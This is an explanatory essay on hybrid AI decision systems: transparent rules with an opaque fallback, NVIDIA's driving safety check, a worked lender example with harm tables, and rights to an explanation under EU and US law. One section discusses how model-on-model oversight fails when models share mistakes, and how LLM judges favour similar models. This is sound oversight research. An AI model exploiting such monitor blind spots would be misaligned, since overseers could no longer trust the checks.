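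Ralf Herrtwich, who directs automotive software at NVIDIA in Germany, gave a different account in a March interview with DVN (2026), a newsletter about driving technology. He said the conventional software checks the paths the learned driver proposes, including ones it would never have produced itself, and filters out the unsafe ones. He estimated that it rejects perhaps 2% of proposed paths and expected this to fall to 0.2%.

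Herrtwich's version is much closer to Simplex. A router that relies on confidence, as Huang's appears to, can leave the learned driver in charge when it is confidently wrong, whereas a check on the path itself doesn't depend on the learned driver's confidence. The two accounts may describe parts of the same system, or Huang may have simplified for a general audience. Either way, the 2% measures how often the filter steps in, not how many dangerous paths get through.

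Huang called the conventional software traceable, but it is more complex than a braking rule, and he said it took six or seven years to build. It also has to perceive the road correctly before it can judge whether a path is safe. Evidence from driverless use is limited too. In *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push*, Potter reported in October 2026 that none of the European robotaxi, van and truck projects built on NVIDIA's computers was yet running as a full commercial service.

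NVIDIA's product page describes the learned system as "designed for complex, real-world scenarios", so it gets difficult cases as well as routine driving. This doesn't conflict with Simplex, because a difficult case isn't necessarily dangerous. Getting past a broken-down lorry while a police officer waves traffic through is difficult, but a car that can't work out how to do it can stop.

### What makes the reversal possible

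The simple component can take the dangerous cases if every state the complex component may enter has a safe action that a simple program can find or check in time. Braking is usually such an action, and aircraft, which can't stop in mid-air, can circle instead.

The lender has no comparable safe action. Approving a loan may leave a borrower with a debt she can't repay, and refusing it may turn away someone who would have repaid. If only the lender's own losses counted, refusal would be safe and trivial to compute. The lender could then let the network decide unless something looked odd, and refuse the loan if it did, but this would hurt applicants who would have repaid. So whether a safe action exists depends partly on whose harm the designer counts. Many diagnoses have the same problem, since treating a healthy patient and sending a sick one home can both do serious harm.

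Another difference is that the lender's router assesses each application only once, and a wrong refusal may never be discovered. The car's monitor can leave the complex controller in charge in a doubtful case because it will check again a tenth of a second later, while there is still room to brake.

Simple rules can limit a decision even when they can't determine it. Sha's example is a pump that lets patients give themselves morphine after surgery. Nobody can verify the patient's judgement, yet the pump as a whole has to be safe. It can block any dose requested too soon after the last one without measuring the patient's pain. This prevents overdoses but leaves some pain untreated. Similarly, the lender could stop its network from approving any loan whose repayments exceed a third of the applicant's income. This would protect some borrowers from unaffordable debt but wouldn't prevent wrongful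 refusals.

When a case can wait, declining to act or asking a person can serve as the safe action. According to NVIDIA's safety report, a driver-assistance system hands control back to the driver when it fails, while more automated cars must reach a "minimal-risk condition" themselves. If the driver needs three seconds to take over, a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 90 metres in the meantime. A loan applicant can usually wait a few days for a human reviewer, though she may lose the house she wanted to buy. In medicine, deciding whether a patient can wait for a specialist, as with a mild rash, or needs immediate care, as with a stroke, is already part of the diagnosis.

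## Whether the design shrinks what must be trusted

A Simplex car can stop in time even if its complex controller is faulty, because the simple component takes over in dangerous cases. The lender's hybrid instead leaves the difficult applications to the opaque network. How much the hybrid reduces what must be trusted depends on whether one counts the cases the network decides, the share of expected harm that arises in those cases, or the components that have to work.

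Suppose the lender could find out the right decision for all 10,000 applications. The rule list decided 8,000 of them and got 80 wrong. Half of those errors were on 100 hard cases that the rules should have sent to the network, such as applicants whose debts don't show on their records. The network decided the other 2,000, all of them hard, and got 240 wrong. Suppose also that an error on a hard case does ten times as much harm as an error on an easy one, perhaps because hard cases tend to involve larger loans.

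| Applications | Number | Errors | Error rate | Share of errors | Share of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, decided by the rules | 7,900 | 40 | 0.5% | 12.5% | 1% |
| Hard, but kept by the rules | 100 | 40 | 40% | 12.5% | 14% |
| Hard, decided by the network | 2,000 | 240 | 12% | 75% | 85% |

The lender now sends only a fifth of its applications to the network, which cuts its reliance on the network by 80% when measured by number of cases. But those applications account for 75% of the errors and about 85% of the harm.

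The riskiest decisions per case are readable ones, made when a hard case stays with the rules. If an error on an easy case does one unit of harm, a hard case that stays with the rules does 4 units on average, compared with 1.2 for a hard case that reaches the network and 0.005 for an easy case. The rules' overall accuracy of 99% hides this because only 100 of their 8,000 cases are missed hard cases.

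The result depends heavily on the factor of ten, which a real lender would have to estimate. If all errors were equally harmful, the network would account for 75% of the harm. Errors on easy cases could even be the more harmful ones, because they would go uncorrected for longer if staff reviewed every complaint about the network but nobody checked what the rules did. If errors on easy cases were ten times as harmful as the others, they would account for 59% of the harm and the network for 35%.

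### Compared with using the network for everything

The applications in the opaque part would be hard for any model, so a large share of harm there doesn't mean the hybrid made anything worse. The fair comparison is with a lender that sends all 10,000 applications to the network. Assume the network gets 12% of hard cases wrong, including the 100 that the rules missed, and does as well as the rules on easy ones.

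| | Hybrid | Network alone |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque decisions | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Errors | 320 | 292 |
| Total harm | 2,840 | 2,560 |
| Harm from opaque decisions | 2,400 | 2,560 |

The hybrid removes 80% of the opaque decisions but only 6% of the harm they cause, and total harm rises by 11% because of the missed hard cases. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much the lender values 8,000 readable decisions.

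Other assumptions could reverse the result. The hybrid would do less harm overall if the network got more than about 4% of easy cases wrong, eight times the rules' error rate. It would also do less harm if training the network mainly on hard cases cut its errors on those 2,000 cases from 240 to below 212. That improvement looks doubtful, because when Heile and colleagues specialised their fallback in this way, it got smaller but no more accurate.

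The best argument for the hybrid may be one that averages leave out: it limits how many people a broken network can affect. Suppose a botched update makes the network no better than a coin flip. The lender that uses it for every application then causes 14,450 units of harm, while the hybrid causes 10,440 because its rules still decide 8,000 applications as before. This protection works even if nobody foresees the fault, but it is weak against milder faults. If the update only doubled the network's error rate on every kind of case, the hybrid would still be slightly worse, with 5,240 units of harm compared with 5,120.

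### Where real hybrids make their errors

The lender's figures are invented, but the same calculation can be done with real data from the appendix to the Multistage Defer Trees paper. Heile and colleagues report each system's deferral rate, overall accuracy and accuracy on deferred cases. The fallback's share of all errors is the deferral rate times the error rate on deferred cases, divided by the overall error rate. The systems in the table could defer at most 25% of cases.

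| Dataset | Cases deferred | Error rate, readable trees | Error rate, fallback | Share of errors made by the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing websites | 19% | 0.6% | 12.0% | 83% |
| Pol | 15% | 0.4% | 8.1% | 79% |
| Online shopping | 20% | 4.3% | 30.3% | 64% |
| Bike rentals | 15% | 2.6% | 19.2% | 57% |
| Adult Income | 22% | 8.7% | 29.5% | 49% |
| Diamonds | 16% | 8.0% | 27.8% | 40% |
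| Madeline | 11% | 11.7% | 30.1% | 24% |
| Rl | 14% | 19.5% | 25.4% | 18% |
| COMPAS | 12% | 32.6% | 36.5% | 14% |
| Jasmine | 6% | 17.5% | 32.8% | 11% |

(Pol, Madeline, Rl and Jasmine are standard benchmark tasks.)

The fallback has a higher error rate than the transparent model on all ten datasets, but how concentrated the errors are varies widely. The lender, with 75% of its errors in a fifth of its cases, is near the top of the range. Heile and colleagues' own comparison, which uses a single deferring tree instead of several, has an even wider spread. On Pol, the error rate was 6.56% in the deferred region and 0.07% outside it. On COMPAS, the rates were 36.2% and 31.6%.

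On the datasets at the top of the table, a good model can predict nearly every case correctly. The readable trees take the cases that are almost certain, and nearly all the errors occur in the opaque part. On COMPAS, near the bottom, much of the outcome is chance. Deferring the hardest eighth of the defendants hardly concentrates the errors, so 86% of the errors are in decisions that anyone can read. A defendant can see exactly why the tree labelled him likely to reoffend, but the tree is still wrong about a third of the time.

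Deferral does not cause the errors to concentrate among the deferred websites. An XGBoost model trained on all the phishing data was right on 88.0% of those websites, the same as the specialised fallback. A company that used XGBoost for every website would make as many errors on them, but would have no readable rule showing which websites they were.

### What reviewers and auditors gain

Knowing where the errors are is useful to a lender with limited staff. Suppose its reviewers can check 500 applications and correct every error they see. They prevent 128 units of harm if the network decides everything and they pick applications at random, and 600 if they pick from the hybrid's deferred cases. With this review, the hybrid's total harm is 2,240, compared with 2,432 for the network with random review.

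However, the lender could get this benefit without letting the rules decide any applications. It could let the network decide them all and use the rule list only to pick which ones to review. The reviewers would again prevent 600 units of harm, and the total would be 1,960, the lowest of the three. So the reduction in harm comes from sorting the cases, and the hybrid adds readable decisions and protection against a broken network.

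The assumption that reviewers correct every error is also generous. To check a decision under line 1, a reviewer only has to look up the payment record. Review matters most for the deferred applications, but it also takes the most effort there, because she gets the network's answer without its reasons. She has to assess the applicant from scratch or accept the answer.

Ferry and colleagues hope that people could "possibly certify" the readable part. That is realistic for simple rules, but a certificate covers less harm than its 80% coverage suggests. If the lender's auditor proves that the rules are wrong on at most 1% of the cases they keep, the rules can still make up to 80 errors. Those errors could do 80 units of harm if they were all on easy cases, or 440 as in the example, and the certificate would be the same. To limit the harm more tightly, the auditor needs a separate error bound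 for the applicants most likely to be missed hard cases, which requires some idea of who they are.

Even perfect rules for the easy cases would save only 40 units. Catching all 100 missed hard cases would save 280, and so would making the network 1.4 percentage points more accurate on its 2,000 cases. An organisation that spends most of its effort on the readable part because it is the part people can work on may be improving the wrong part.

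The fallback can also shrink. Since each deferred region is a box, some of the fallback's tests have only one possible result within it. If everyone in a box uses more than 20% of their credit, a test for "more than 10%" is redundant. Heile and colleagues removed such tests separately for each box. On phishing websites, the number of tests needed for a deferred case fell from 4,071 for the original model to 1,985, though part of that drop came from the specialised training. On COMPAS it fell from 1,049 to 798, and on a set of Android apps from 9,009 to 8,042. A smaller model is easier for a verification program to handle, but 798 tests are no easier for a person to follow than 1,049.

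A more radical step is to make the fallback readable as well. Heile and colleagues tried a single decision tree as the fallback, which leaves no opaque component. In most cases the result was much better than one near-optimal tree alone. They also tried an explainable boosting machine, which adds up the separate effects of single features and pairs of features, each of which a person can plot. It kept up with XGBoost on some datasets but fell behind on others, notably bike rentals and phishing. It makes sense to try these options before accepting an opaque fallback, because they reduce how much must be trusted, whereas the transparent share only measures it.

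### The router as a new point of failure

The third measure is the components that have to work, and a hybrid usually has more of them than an opaque model alone. If the lender sends every case to the network, it depends on the credit records and the network. With a hybrid, it also depends on the rule list, which has to be right about the easy cases and recognise the hard ones.

The cost of a bad router is easy to work out here. There are 2,100 hard cases, and each one that stays with the rules has a 40% chance of a wrong decision instead of 12%. If the router misses a share $m$ of them, and those chances stay the same, the total harm is

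$$2{,}560 + 5{,}880\,m.$$

The lender's router misses 100 of the 2,100 hard cases, and the harm is 2,840. If it missed all of them, the harm would be 8,440, more than three times as much as with the network alone, and the transparent share would rise from 80% to 100%. A manager who used that share as a safety target would mistake each increase in harm for an improvement. Manipulated applications also raise both the harm and the transparent share when they push hard cases towards the rules.

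When the rules do the routing, 8,000 applicants get a decision that involves no opaque component. Using a neural network as the router reduces that number to zero, because every case passes through it, although the transparent share is still 80%. A designer who reports a transparent share should therefore also report the share of cases that involve no opaque component.

Adding a component can also reduce what must be trusted, if it catches another component's failures. For example, a second model can check the fallback model, but this helps only to the extent that the two make different mistakes.

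### When the checking model makes the same mistakes

Suppose the lender has a second model decide the same 2,000 hard applications and sends every disagreement to a person. The second model is also wrong 12% of the time. If its errors are independent of the network's, both models are wrong on about 29 applications, so the check catches about 211 of the network's 240 errors. It catches far fewer if both models tend to be wrong on the same applications.

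Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of this similarity. With two possible answers and no information about confidence, it reduces to an older formula,

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{agreement expected by chance}}{1 - \text{agreement expected by chance}},$$

where "agreement" means that both models are right or both are wrong. Independent models score 0 and identical ones 1. The full version, called CAPA, also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes account of the probability each model gives to each answer.

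The lender's two models would agree by chance on 78.9% of the applications. At $\kappa = 0.5$ they agree on 89.4%, and both are wrong on about 134 applications instead of 29, so the check misses more than half of the network's errors. It also sends only 211 disagreements to a person instead of 422, which could easily be mistaken for an improvement in the models.

Goel and colleagues computed CAPA for 130 language models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty made only a slight difference, so it doesn't seem to explain the trend.

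Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern with a simpler test. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and four options per question, this happened 60% of the time, while random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even after controlling for company and architecture. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong.

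Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer keys. If the key marks a wrong answer as correct, two good models that both answer correctly will count as making the same error. Such questions make up a larger share of the apparent errors as models improve. Both studies also used models from early 2025 or before and relied mainly on multiple-choice questions. The exact figures are probably out of date, but assuming that models err independently would be hard to justify without new measurements.

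Shared mistakes also distort how models check each other. Goel and colleagues had language models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges they tested favoured models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves because they mark shared mistakes as correct. A cascade that uses one language model to score another's answers could have the same problem and keep an answer it should have escalated.

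Similar models can also affect people who seek a second opinion. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. This comparison exaggerates the harm, because some applicants may have been unsuitable, and 20 good recruiters would also agree about them. But someone wrongly refused by one lender's fallback model would have reason to worry that the next lender's model will make the same mistake.

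### Duties to explain each decision

The law mostly gives individuals a right to an explanation of the decision they received, rather than requiring an organisation to be able to explain a certain share of its decisions. The people who want an explanation are usually those whose applications were refused.

A hybrid with a high transparent share may do little for the applicants it refuses. Suppose the transparent rules decide 80% of all applications but refuse 1,500 applicants, while the network refuses 1,000. Then only 60% of refusals have a readable reason. If the rules only ever approved people, the transparent share could still be 80% while every refusal came from the network. The single rule in Wang's system for juveniles exposed to violence likewise gave only one of the possible outcomes.

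The main EU authority is a 2025 ruling in a case against the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check, although her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved", which Dun & Bradstreet had not given her. The ruling, as summarised in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), requires an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data the company used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims a trade secret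 must show the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's.

The lender can easily explain a refusal under line 1: "You missed two payments. With one, we would have gone on to look at your income and credit use." It can partly explain the network's refusals too, by rerunning an application with changed figures. It might then tell an applicant that the network would have approved her at 30% credit use instead of 45%. That would be true even though nobody can follow how the network works. But it gives only one change that would have led to approval and leaves out the principles behind the refusal, so it's doubtful whether it would be enough on its own. The ruling doesn't ban opaque models, but it makes the lender's 2,000 deferred cases much harder to defend than the other 8,000.

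Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. It covers decisions with legal or similarly serious effects that rely on certain high-risk systems. Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, notes that systems for judging people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right, so it will probably matter most for decisions that a person formally makes based on an AI system's output. Those decisions may fall outside the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. A lender could not avoid the duty to explain by having an employee approve whatever the network recommends.

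It is not entirely clear when applicants can start relying on Article 86. The AI Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, and none of the exceptions listed in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* names Article 86. But according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, a 2026 amendment delayed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify systems such as credit scoring as high-risk. Until then, an applicant relying on Article 86 would have to argue that a system can be high-risk before the classification rules apply, so she would probably do better to rely on the GDPR.

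In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act imposes an older but narrower duty on lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires lenders to state the principal reasons, and it isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. Software that estimates after the fact which factors drove a neural network's decision is a weak basis for such a description, because different tools can give different answers.

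The commentary covers a design much like a hybrid, in which a scoring system leaves some applications in a "gray band" for a person to assess. If that person refuses the loan, the reasons have to come from both stages. By analogy, if the lender's network refuses an applicant, she should learn what kept her from being approved under line 2 and what counted against her in the network. The first part is simple, for instance that she had no steady income.

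American lenders must give these reasons only for adverse decisions, so the lender could limit the opaque network to approving loans. The 1,000 applicants it would have refused would go to a loan officer, who would decide independently and give her own reasons. No applicant would then be refused by a model that nobody can explain, though the network could still do harm by approving loans that people can't repay.
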